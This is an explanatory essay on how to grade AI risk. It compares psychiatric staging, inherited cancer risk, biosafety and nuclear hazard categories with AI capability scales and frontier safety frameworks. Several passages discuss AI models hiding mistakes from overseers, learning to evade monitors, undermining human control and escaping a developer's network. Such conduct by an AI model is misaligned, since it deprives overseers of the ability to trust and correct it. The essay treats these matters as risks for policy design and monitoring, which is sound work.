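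The psychologist Ricardo Carrión and colleagues sorted 171 people into four stages and followed them for three years. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues used the stages to script conversations with chatbots, so they report the conversion rates in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025). The group sizes come from a systematic review by Clarke, Soons and colleagues, *The progress in the field of clinical staging for mental disorders* (2025).

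| Stage | People | Converted | Did not convert, per 100 | Treated to prevent one conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Negative" symptoms only, such as withdrawal | 46 | 6% | 94 | 33 |
| 2. Moderate, weakened psychotic symptoms | 53 | 11% | 89 | 18 |
| 3. Severe, weakened psychotic symptoms | 39 | 28% | 72 | 7 |
| 4. Schizophrenia-like psychosis | 33 | 49% | 51 | 4 |

The last column is a calculation that assumes treatment would halve the conversion rate at every stage. On that assumption, doctors would have to treat 33 people at stage 1 to prevent one case of psychotic illness, but only four at stage 4.

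People who did not convert within three years might have converted later. *Transition to Psychosis in Individuals at Clinical High Risk* (Salazar De Pablo, Radua and colleagues, 2023) combined 130 studies of 9,222 people and found that 15% had converted after one year, 25% after three years and 28% after more than four. If the rates in Carrión's study kept rising in the same proportion, about 93, 88, 69 and 45 of every 100 people would still not have converted.

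The late rise may be steeper than that. Cadenhead, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) are tracing people who took part in North American studies 5 to 22 years earlier (*Predictors and Moderators of Long-Term Outcome of Persons at Clinical High Risk*). Of the first 504 people found, 18% had converted, half of them after their last contact with the original study. Doubling Carrión's rates to match would leave 88, 78 and 44 non-converters per 100 at the first three stages. At stage 4, it would mean that nearly everyone converts, which is hard to believe. These results are preliminary, and the people found so far may differ from the other 1,680.

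Even the three-year figures are uncertain. Stage 4 had only 33 people, so its observed rate of 49% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about a third to two thirds. People at that stage arguably had the illness already. Some people at stages 1 and 2 were taking antidepressants, which Clarke and colleagues say may have prevented conversions, so the rates without treatment could be higher.

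Still, most people at the first three stages would probably never have become psychotic, which supports McGorry's rule of giving the safest treatment first. European guidance recommends starting with a form of cognitive behavioural therapy. *The Staging Model in Psychosis and Preventive Interventions* (van der Gaag, Mei and colleagues, 2026) lists the analyses that pool trials of this therapy. Most found that it roughly halved conversions to psychosis at 12 months, although one that compared many treatments at once found none superior. The therapy can also help people who were never going to convert, since many of them are unwell in other ways. In one study the paper cites, only 46% of high-risk patients had fully recovered after two years.

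Anyone grading AI models can use the same reasoning. At a level where most models would never cause a disaster, requirements should be cheap and do little damage, and costly ones should be reserved for higher levels. The numbers are harder to reuse, because nobody can fill in the "converted" column for AI models. The stakes also justify many more false alarms. If a safeguard costs $10 million and would reliably prevent a $100 billion disaster, it is worth having even if only one model in 5,000 would otherwise have caused one.

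Concentrating on a high-risk group can miss most cases. In psychiatry, one London service for high-risk patients had seen only 4.1% of the people who later came in with a first psychotic episode. Similarly, a graded scheme could manage the most capable models well and still miss most of the harm, if the harm came mainly from ordinary models that millions of people use.

Inherited cancer risk is a purer case, since the person has no symptoms. Women with a harmful variant of the gene BRCA1 have roughly a 70% chance of breast cancer by the age of 80, and more than a 40% chance of ovarian cancer, compared with lifetime risks of about 13% and 1% for women in general. Some carriers have both breasts removed while they are healthy, which lowers their risk of breast cancer by about 90%. Guidelines also recommend removing the ovaries and fallopian tubes, usually between the ages of 35 and 40. Carriers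 of a harmful BRCA2 variant can generally wait until 40 to 45, because their ovarian cancers are less common and usually come later. With no disease to stage, doctors match drastic surgery to the size and timing of the risk a woman would face without it.

Genetic laboratories often find variants whose effects are unknown, and doctors advise against preventive surgery on that evidence alone. Under Anthropic's 2024 rule, by contrast, a model was treated as over the threshold if the company could not show that it was far enough below. Both rules are sensible, because unnecessary surgery injures the patient, whereas unnecessary safeguards mainly burden the developer and its customers. Caution is also more important with AI because attackers study safeguards and look for ways around them, a problem that doctors don't face with cancer.

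### Laboratories and nuclear buildings

Laboratory scientists and nuclear engineers routinely grade hazards before anything has gone wrong. In biosafety, scientists first place a microbe in one of four risk groups, based on how seriously it can harm people and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. They then choose one of four containment levels for the work, based on the risk group, what the staff will do with the microbe, how much of it they will grow and whether the procedure could release it into the air.

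A microbe's risk group and the biosafety level required for working with it often match, but they don't have to. American guidelines put HIV in Risk Group 3, yet a hospital laboratory can test patients' blood for it at Biosafety Level 2. A team that produces the virus in concentrated form needs Level 3 because that work is more dangerous. Anthropic's original AI Safety Levels used one label for both how dangerous a model was and what precautions it required.

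An AI scheme that separated hazard from safeguards from the start would give each model one capability level, then set its safeguards according to how the developer meant to use it. A model that ten employees use on an isolated network could need fewer safeguards than the same model sold to the public. Biosafety has a large advantage here because its risk groups are based on decades of recorded infections.

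The US Department of Energy's system for grading nuclear facilities relies less on past accidents. It places a building in Hazard Category 1 if a release of its radioactive material could have significant consequences beyond the site, Category 2 if they could be significant across the site, and Category 3 if they would be significant only close to the release. Under the 1992 version of the standard, a building reached Category 3 with 8.4 grams of plutonium-239 and Category 2 with 900 grams.

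Analysts set the category by assuming an unmitigated release. They may consider what form the material is in and how easily it would disperse, but they ignore ventilation filters, fire suppression and other safety features. Counting those features would make the categorization circular. If good filters could move a building into a lower category, the operator would face weaker requirements, possibly including weaker requirements for the filters. The building would then be in the wrong category as soon as the filters failed.

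The same logic favours grading an AI model by what it could do without safeguards. Theft of the model's weights is roughly equivalent to releasing it without safeguards, because the thief avoids nearly all of them at once. Shah and colleagues describe how Google DeepMind first tests whether a model has a dangerous capability without safeguards. If it doesn't, the developer can base its safety case on that fact. Otherwise, the developer must add safeguards and have a red team, people who play the attackers, try to get past them.

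The nuclear comparison makes the hazards of AI seem more predictable than they are. Physicists can calculate the dose a person would receive from a given amount of plutonium at a given distance, but an analyst predicting the effects of a stolen model has to guess who would steal it and what they would want.

### When the model has a harmful tendency

Misalignment, unlike misuse, is a condition of the model itself. A model that tends to hide its mistakes from the people who check its work has that tendency whether or not a criminal ever uses the model, much as a patient has high blood pressure between visits to the doctor. The language of disease therefore fits quite well. Developers should look for the tendency, find its cause and try to correct it, while limiting the damage it could do in the meantime.

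Shah and colleagues propose both kinds of response. They would train the model under better supervision so that it doesn't acquire harmful aims. In case that fails, they would also treat it as an untrusted insider, like an employee who might be a spy, by monitoring it and restricting what it can access. Defenses against misuse mainly keep the wrong people from using a capability, so strengthening those defenses alone would not address a harmful propensity in the model itself.

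Propensities are hard to diagnose because, as *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines them, they show in real deployment, and a laboratory test can only sample them under somewhat artificial conditions. A capability is easier to confirm, because a model only has to complete a task once to show that it can. Even after behaving honestly a thousand times, a model may still deceive someone under conditions the testers didn't think of.

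Treatment can also hide a problem without fixing it. Shah and colleagues warn that if developers train a model to avoid behaviour that a monitor detects, the model may learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. Doctors face a mild version of this problem when a painkiller relieves a symptom and delays the diagnosis.

Because of these differences, rule-makers may find it more useful to record whether a harmful propensity is present, how often it appears and in what circumstances than to grade it on a numbered scale. How much the finding matters depends on the model's capability. A weak model that tries to deceive its developers is mostly a research problem, but a highly capable model that does so should not be running unsupervised. A scheme could record propensity and capability separately, as kidney specialists do with filtration and albumin, and add requirements when either result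 is bad.

The two overlap somewhat, because refusing dangerous requests is itself a propensity. Refusal training, one of the most common safeguards against misuse, works by changing what a model tends to do. The comparison with illness also has limits here. Every copy of a model shares the same tendency, so a fault that would affect one patient in a clinic can affect millions of conversations on the same day. But a developer can withdraw the model and return to an earlier version, which a doctor can't do for a patient.

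### Whether to keep the medical comparison

A sceptic could fairly say that all this counts against using medicine as a model. Medical stages have authority because researchers followed thousands of patients and recorded what happened to them. If a company describes its models in stages, readers may assume that similar evidence supports the levels, when none does. The comparison also suggests a steady, natural progression, which makes a company's decision to build a more dangerous system sound like something that happened to it. Biosafety and nuclear hazard grading fit better and are less misleading, so designers might as well start with those.

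Much of that is right, and it is a good reason to keep the word "stage" out of AI policy and to copy the structure of laboratory and nuclear-site schemes, which judge the hazard and the precautions separately. But van der Gaag and colleagues point out that the lines between prediabetes and diabetes, or between slightly raised and high blood pressure, are arbitrary, and that doctors still find them useful for deciding whom to treat. A capability threshold can likewise be useful without marking a natural boundary. Unlike doctors, who could check their lines against what happened to patients, AI developers mostly can't check their thresholds against outcomes.

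Medicine also has the best-documented failures of grading itself, and several of them can occur when what is being graded is not a disease. Stage migration, for example, has an equivalent in AI. If testers get better at drawing out what models can do, they will move some models up a level, and the average number of incidents per model could fall at both levels without anything becoming safer. A regulator would have to count incidents across all the models to notice that safety had not improved.

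## Choosing what to grade

Designers of a graded scheme must first choose what the levels measure. The four main options are general ability, a combination of properties such as autonomy and competence, ability in particular dangerous domains, and the amount of computation used in training. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, is a useful test case because it is very capable in some domains and less so in others.

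### General ability

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes a scale called "Levels of AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The scale is a grid with one column for narrow systems, which do a clearly defined task, and another for general systems, which do a wide range of mental work and can learn new skills. Every row except the lowest compares a system with adults who already have the relevant skill.

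| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
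| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

A general system gets the highest level it reaches on most tasks. In 2023, ChatGPT wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but performed most other tasks, including mathematics, at the Emerging level, so its overall level was Emerging.

GPT-6.2 Astra clearly belongs in the general column, but its row is hard to determine. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the previous version found unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. After 41 hours, with no ideas from the experts supervising it, it had an attack that worked against the official release. Few professionals could do that, so a rater might call the model Exceptional at cyberattack. It also solved 78% of 41 bugs from OpenAI's own research, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. To turn such results into one level,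 the rater needs to know which tasks count and how many of them make up "most".

Morris and colleagues deliberately left both questions open and did not propose a benchmark. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of settling claims about AGI, adds that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail and that there is no fixed procedure for revising the levels. Two careful raters could easily disagree about whether GPT-6.2 Astra is Competent or Expert.

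Having only two columns for generality is also a limitation. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that generality is a matter of degree. Their paper *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades it in several levels.

The main problem for safety is that most of the tasks have nothing to do with serious harm, and adding more columns would not fix it. A model that is outstanding at virology and poor at law could get the same overall level as one with those skills reversed. Morris and colleagues warned that a system might become good at chemical engineering before it became good at ethical reasoning, and suggested adding tests for the dangerous abilities in Anthropic's AI Safety Levels.

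*Four Phases of AGI*, an online essay aimed at decision-makers without technical training, divides general ability more coarsely and names the risks to work on in each phase:

- Below-human AGI can do many tasks but is worse than people on average. Its risks include biased output, fraud and help with building weapons.
- Human-level AGI can do a wide range of valuable human work. It could put people out of work and concentrate power in the hands of its owners.
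- Moderately superhuman AGI regularly does things that no known person could do. People might lose control of it, but would have a chance of regaining it.
- Superintelligent AGI would win any conflict with humanity, so developers would have to make its aims safe beforehand.

Under the essay's plan, developers would keep AI systems below the level of ability at which one with harmful aims would doom humanity, and would raise that ceiling only as control methods improve. According to the essay, the phases are blurry. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, could be human-level or, judged on its hacking, moderately superhuman. The last boundary is even harder to use, because nobody can safely test whether an AI system would win a conflict with humanity.

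One reader of the essay objected that "human-level" is a useful idea only when AI systems are far from it, just as "towards the house" can guide a person two miles from home but means nothing indoors. When systems are close to human ability, the reader argued, people should look at separate skills such as planning and memory.

General scales suit harms that come from broad ability. To replace a whole job, an employer needs a system that can do most of the job's tasks, so overall ability is a reasonable guide to job losses. Morris and colleagues expected large economic disruption at the Expert level.

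### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) assesses AI systems for three properties that together could let a machine replace a person. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions with little human supervision. It has strong generality if it can do a wide range of tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for, and can learn new ones. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general system must do so across a broad range of tasks.

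The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, puts each system in a "risk tier" based on how many of these properties it has. The first four rows below follow the institute's examples.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Risk tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | Weak | Weak | Strong | 1 |
| GPT-4 | Weak | Strong | Weak | 1 |
| OpenAI's o3 | Weak | Strong | Strong | 2 |
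| MuZero, which plays games | Not stated | Strong | Strong | At least 2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Strong | Strong | Strong | 3 |

GPT-6.2 Astra is general for the same reasons as GPT-4. It also counts as intelligent, since the institute accepted o3's human-level reasoning and PhD-level science as sufficient. The previous version's browser attack is good evidence of autonomy.

A developer's obligations depend heavily on the tier. At tier 1, the developer needs a safety audit before release. At tier 2, it must register the training with a national authority, and regulators must approve an estimate showing that the risk of major harm is low enough. At tier 3, the authority must approve a safety plan before training starts, and the developer must prove mathematically that the system will stay under control. Nobody has produced such a proof for a large language model, so tier 3 would currently amount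 to a ban on releasing one.

Counting how many of the three properties a system has makes some sense if the worry is losing control of AI. A brilliant program that only folds proteins has few ways to resist being switched off, and a general but incompetent one would probably fail if it tried to resist. A system with all three properties is more worrying than the separate risks from each property added together.

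The count works badly for misuse because it ignores what the abilities are for. MuZero's tier is at least as high as o3's, so its developer would need official approval of a risk estimate for a program that plays chess and video games. Tier 1, which includes AlphaFold, would also include a specialised program that designed new toxins better than any chemist, and the developer of that program could train it without telling anyone.

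### Separate scales for each danger

Most frontier safety frameworks deal with misuse by grading dangerous domains separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers three domains: biology and chemistry, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement (the ability to advance AI research). All three use the labels "High" and "Critical", but each has its own definitions and tests.

In biology, High concerns a novice trying to make a known pathogen, and Critical concerns an expert trying to make a new one. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model is Critical in cyberattack if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

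The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the levels that OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra and another model it released at the same time:

| Model | Cyberattack | Biology and chemistry | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | High | High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical | High | Below High |

No single level describes GPT-6.2 Astra well. If a regulator used its highest level for everything, OpenAI would need the strictest biological safeguards too, and might have to turn away many biologists with legitimate questions. The two models would also look identical, although only Astra has reached High in AI research. If the regulator used the lowest level, Astra would have too little protection against hackers. An average would be wrong for both biology and hacking.

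Levels in different domains also change at different times, so a regulator watching only biology can miss a larger change in hacking ability. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports results from the hardest simulated company network used by the UK's AI Security Institute. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break in, GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before a technical fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12. In biology, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump.

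Researchers call AI abilities "jagged" when they are uneven across tasks, and Bengio and colleagues say this makes them difficult to assess with a single measure. An overall score can hide commercially important differences. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra had the top score on an index of general capability in September 2026 but did not lead on software engineering.

Some evidence supports comparing models by a single number. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight mental abilities in several AI systems and found profiles of broadly the same shape. Language and factual memory were among the strongest abilities in nearly all the systems, and planning was among the weakest. If all models had the same shape of profile, a model's overall level would be enough to work out its level in each ability.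 But these are general mental abilities, and a developer can train a model much harder in one applied domain than in another. Astra and Sol came from the same company on the same day, and their levels already differ.

Google DeepMind has also moved towards profiles. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose measuring ten mental faculties, including reasoning, memory and attention. For each, they would report the percentage of a representative sample of adults that the system outperforms. Three of the researchers had worked on *Levels of AGI*. Such a profile could help explain why a model fails at a task, but a score for attention is a poor guide to how much the model would help a bioterrorist. Burnell and colleagues agree that researchers still need to establish how the faculties relate to real-world performance.

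Doctors also face uneven measurements and often combine them, as in cancer staging and the kidney disease grid. This works because the measurements help predict the same outcomes, such as death or kidney failure, and researchers have followed enough patients to learn which combinations are worse.

A model's abilities in cyberattack and biology mostly lead to different harms. Filters that block questions about pathogens don't protect a hospital's computers. Rule-makers should therefore usually set separate levels for each ability, with separate requirements.

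Grading abilities together makes more sense when several of them contribute to the same harm. A model that escaped from its developer would probably need to break out of a secure network, plan for weeks and pay for computers to run on. A grid that covered all three abilities would be more informative than a grid for any one of them. Abilities should also be considered together when protecting a model against theft, because a thief gets all of them at once. The model's most dangerous domain should therefore determine how well the developer guards the weights.

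Domain scales have two weaknesses of their own. They cover only the dangers that someone thought of in advance, so a model could be harmless in all three of OpenAI's domains and still be dangerous in a fourth. Their results also come late. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. That was far too late to decide whether to train the model, but it left time to fix a safeguard. OpenAI did so after SecureBio found that an early version of the model rarely refused one kind of dangerous request when its filters were off.

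### Training compute

The EU and the United States based their thresholds on training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. A developer can calculate it before training starts, while plans are still easy to change, and a regulator can check the arithmetic without running any tests. A regulator could infer from GPT-6.2 Astra's training compute that the model was large, but not that it was more dangerous in cyberattack than in biology.

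A compute threshold also becomes less informative over time. As Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains, better algorithms or training data reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability. A model below the threshold this year can therefore match one that was above it a few years ago.

Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, collects three that roughly agree. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a threefold improvement each year, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed fourfold. But *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, estimates that the compute needed halves every two months.

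How quickly training becomes more efficient matters a great deal to lawmakers. Suppose a model with a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations to train. If efficiency improves threefold a year, developers could train an equally capable model with 10²⁵ operations after about two years. If it improves sixtyfold a year, they could do so after about seven months, which is less time than most legislatures need to change a law.

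The high estimate comes from comparing the first model to reach each level of ability with later models that reach it using less compute. A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that the result depends heavily on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models look like a huge improvement partly because the first ones were so inefficient. This is a good reason not to treat sixtyfold as the normal rate of scientific progress. Regulators should still take the figure seriously, because they need to know how soon a smaller developer could match a dangerous model, even if the first version was inefficient.

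Regulators could try to correct for this by using "effective compute", which multiplies the operation count by the gain in efficiency. They would then have to decide whether that gain is closer to threefold or sixtyfold, and the measure would no longer be simple.

Compute used after training also weakens the connection. Reasoning systems work through a problem at length before answering, and Bengio and colleagues credit them with much of the recent progress on complex tasks in mathematics, coding and science. For the browser attack, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest reasoning setting and let it delegate parts of the task to up to 64 subagents. Neither changed the amount of compute used to train the model.

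The Future of Life Institute tries to cover the compute used both to train a system and to run it. Its fourth tier prohibits any system that used more than 10²⁷ operations in training or uses more than 10²⁰ operations a second when running. But a slower system could do as much work as a faster one by running for longer.

### Autonomy, tools and scale of use

Suppose a company sells the same model as a chatbot that can only write text and as an agent that can run programs for days. The Future of Life Institute counts autonomy towards a system's tier, so the agent might be one tier higher. Morris and colleagues would give both the same level and describe their autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that works alone. They argue that greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but that developers can still choose less.

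Distinguishing a model's ability to work alone from its permission to do so resolves part of this disagreement. A model that can complete a week-long cyberattack without help keeps that ability even if its developer offers it only as a chatbot, and a thief who copied the weights could use it. The capability level should therefore include this ability, and the description of how the developer deploys the model should cover whether it may work alone and who supervises it.

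Tools are harder to place because they change what a system can do. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system with its built-in tools, because the model alone is no longer a good guide to how the product will perform. They accept the odd result that a model seems to become more intelligent when someone writes better software around it, much as a person might with a calculator.

Safety tests should include tools that an attacker could easily add, even if the developer does not supply them. Anyone who stole a model could connect it to a program that runs code, so testing it without one would understate the danger. A robotic laboratory that only the developer owns belongs in the description of the deployment instead, because an attacker could not use it.

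A safety scale also needs to assume a more skilled user than a scale of general progress does, because one person who knows how to get the best from a dangerous model may be enough to cause a disaster. Morris and colleagues want tests that resemble ordinary use, which is a sensible way to describe a product. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert in theory but suggested that it might be only Competent in practice, because most people found it too hard to write good instructions.

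The number of users should be assessed as part of the deployment. More users means more people who might attempt something harmful, but it does not make the model better at helping any one of them. The number of copies working together can affect capability, because 64 subagents may finish a job that one could not. A capability level should therefore specify how many copies the testers ran and for how long.

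### Matching the scale to the decision

A designer should start with the harm, work out which ability it depends on, and grade that ability as directly as the available time allows. Biological weapons and cyberattack need separate scales. Loss of control needs a combination of autonomy, hacking and other relevant skills, preferably in a grid that shows each result. General ability is a better guide to job losses. Some harms, such as teenagers becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots, depend less on ability than on reach, and for those the number and age of the users would be more useful than any of these scales.

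A regulator may have to decide before the best measure is available. Before training, there is no finished model to test, so the regulator has to rely on planned compute and the performance of earlier models. Compute is good enough for deciding which developers must register and run tests. If the threshold is a little too low, some developers will run unnecessary tests, which is much less harmful than missing a dangerous model. The regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improve, which would gradually bring smaller developers under the rules.

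Once a model exists, test results in each domain should replace compute as the basis for choosing safeguards. A model that can't help with any serious attack doesn't need defences against professional thieves just because it took 10²⁶ operations to train, but a smaller model that can replace a virologist does.

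## How many levels, and where the lines go

A rule-maker who grades an AI ability, such as helping with cyberattacks, has to choose how many levels to use. Each added level lets the safety requirements fit the ability more closely but also creates more work, and a simple calculation shows roughly how quickly the benefit of adding levels shrinks.

### What each extra level adds

Suppose the hazards of different models are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 1, and safeguards can be set anywhere on the same scale. A model with a hazard of 0.7 ideally has safeguards of 0.7. Weaker safeguards leave the public under-protected, and stronger ones burden the developer and its customers with protection they don't need. Let the loss be the square of the gap between hazard and safeguard, so that a gap twice as wide is four times as bad.

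The rule-maker has to require the same safeguards from every model in a level, and does best by setting them at the level's midpoint. With only one level, every model gets safeguards of 0.5, and the average loss is 1/12. With k equal levels, the gaps are 1/k as large, so the average loss is

1 / (12k²)

| Levels | Lines between them | Average loss | Share of the original loss removed by the last line |
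|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.083 | |
| 2 | 1 | 0.021 | 75% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.009 | 14% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.005 | 5% |

A binary rule draws one line between two levels, which already removes three quarters of the loss. Whether to add more levels depends on the burden of running each one. If each extra level imposed a burden of 0.005 on the same scale, the rule-maker should stop at three, because a fourth would reduce the loss by only 0.004.

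So far, too much and too little protection have counted as equally bad. For catastrophic risks, too little is usually worse. Suppose a shortfall causes nine times the loss of an excess of the same size. The best safeguards for each level are then those suited to a point three quarters of the way up it, and the average loss is 0.188 with one level and 0.047 with two. The first line still removes three quarters of the loss, but this reduction is more than twice as large as when both errors counted equally. If each level adds 0.005 to the loss, a fourth level would be worth having.

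Giving shortfalls more weight raises the safeguards within each level but doesn't move the lines. The lines move if mistakes matter more for more dangerous models. If the weight given to a gap in either direction is proportional to the model's hazard, the best place for a single line is about 0.62 instead of 0.5. Rule-makers should therefore put lines closer together towards the dangerous end of the scale.

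Testing errors reduce the value of extra levels because some models near a line get safeguards meant for the adjacent level. Suppose costs are equal again and tests can place a model up to 0.25 too high or too low, with every error in that range equally likely. The average loss is then 0.031 with two levels, 0.023 with three and 0.021 with four. The fourth level reduces the loss by little more than half as much as it would with perfect tests. Levels much narrower than the likely error are hardly worth adding.

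If tests are unreliable and too little protection could cause serious harm, developers should also add safeguards before a test result reaches the line. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends a "safety buffer" that is wider where measurement is worse and at higher levels. The right width is hard to determine. Anthropic dropped a sixfold buffer from its policy in October 2024, saying the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure.

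### The case for a single line

Binary rules have advantages that the calculation leaves out. A regulator with one threshold only has to decide whether each model crosses it, and so does a judge if the developer appeals. Journalists and employees can understand the decision without learning a scale.

A single line is also harder to argue around. With four levels, a developer that wants to avoid the top one can argue for the level below, which sounds like a reasonable compromise. Under a binary rule, it would have to argue that the model belongs with the harmless ones, which is much harder if the model is dangerous.

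On the other hand, with a single line, a developer whose model is slightly over it takes on the full set of duties at once. This gives the developer a strong reason to test leniently or to stop improving the model just short of the line. Spreading the duties over several levels weakens that incentive.

The binary approach is most convincing for harms that nobody should ever accept. Raman and colleagues argue that intolerable risks are absolute, and that no benefit could justify failing to make every reasonable effort to avoid them. They cite a survey in which almost 97% of experts thought it technically feasible to halt development or deployment immediately when a model crosses an intolerable-risk threshold.

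A graded scheme can include a prohibition at the top. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), AI companies would agree on the limits and would need safeguards in place before each step up.

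### How developers have drawn their lines

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its four levels (low, medium, high and critical) with two thresholds, High and Critical. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that each threshold now maps to specific commitments. OpenAI lost very little by this change, because the old line between low and medium did not affect whether it could deploy a model.

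OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model High if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This distinction is easier to explain than a cutoff on a scale, but a Critical model isn't always more dangerous than a High one. A model that helped thousands of novices make a known pathogen would be High, while one that helped a single expert design a highly dangerous new pathogen would be Critical, even if the first was likely to kill more people.

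The online essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new version's structure more sensible than the old one's but expresses moderate worry about where the thresholds are, especially for cyberattacks.

OpenAI also has no level above Critical. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at that level for cyberattack, and a model far better at hacking would get the same label. By then the company had started rewriting the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the document dated from 2023, and models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds it described.

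Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, has two kinds of capability level. At the "Critical Capability Levels", a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The newer "Tracked Capability Levels" cover significant risks that appear earlier. For example, a model reaches the tracked level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that do significant but not severe harm. It reaches the critical level if the additional harm expected from the same people is severe.

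The other new level concerns a model's ability to understand its own situation and get around basic oversight. A model reaches it when Google DeepMind can no longer rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control if no further safeguards were added. Cyberattack still has only a critical level. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tracked levels but criticises the company for still relying on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

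Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels. When a model reaches one, staff assess how close the model is to the critical level. If it is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, they may move the alert threshold. Moving it is sensible if the first alert was set too low, but a company that moves the alert every time a model reaches it will get no useful warning.

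The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework has a yellow line, which serves as an early warning, and a red line for intolerable risk. Developers can release models in the green zone with routine monitoring. Models in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and for those in the red zone the framework calls for suspending development or deployment. Like OpenAI's scheme, it has only two lines, and the red one is close to a binary prohibition.

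Anthropic has expressed the most doubt about numbered levels. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define tests one level ahead of its models, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

Anthropic is right that levels in different domains need not line up, which is a reason to give each domain its own scale. Lines within a single domain can still be useful. Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical or biological weapons. It also suggests that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds might be sensible for automated research.

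| Number of thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Two companies with the same number of thresholds can still draw them in very different places. The clearest example is the highest threshold each company has for automating AI research:

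| Company | What crosses the highest threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind | A model that can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities, at about the same cost |
| Anthropic | Models that can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or a doubling of the rate of AI progress that plausibly comes largely from automation and seems likely to lead to further acceleration |

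If automation tripled the rate of progress and the trend was still accelerating, Anthropic's threshold would be met. OpenAI's speed test would not be met, although a superhuman research scientist might already have triggered its other test. Google DeepMind's threshold would depend on whether AI could replace whole teams.

Even a numerical definition can be hard to apply. Anthropic defines double the rate of progress as two normal years' progress in one year. If researchers normally gain a factor of nine a year from more compute and better algorithms together, they would need to gain a factor of 81 (nine times nine) in one year to meet the threshold. Anthropic revised this threshold in both April and July 2026 and acknowledged that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

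### Working back from tolerable harm

Most of these definitions start with an ability and leave unclear how much harm the company would accept. A rule-maker can instead start with the harm and work back to the ability. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose 100 groups a year try to cause a deadly outbreak, and 0.1% of attempts succeed without AI. That is 0.1 outbreaks a year, or one a decade. A new model without safeguards would raise the success rate to 0.5%, which adds 0.4 outbreaks a year. If the public will tolerate an increase of 0.05 a year, or one extra outbreak every 20 years, safeguards must prevent 0.35 of the 0.4 added outbreaks, or 87.5%.

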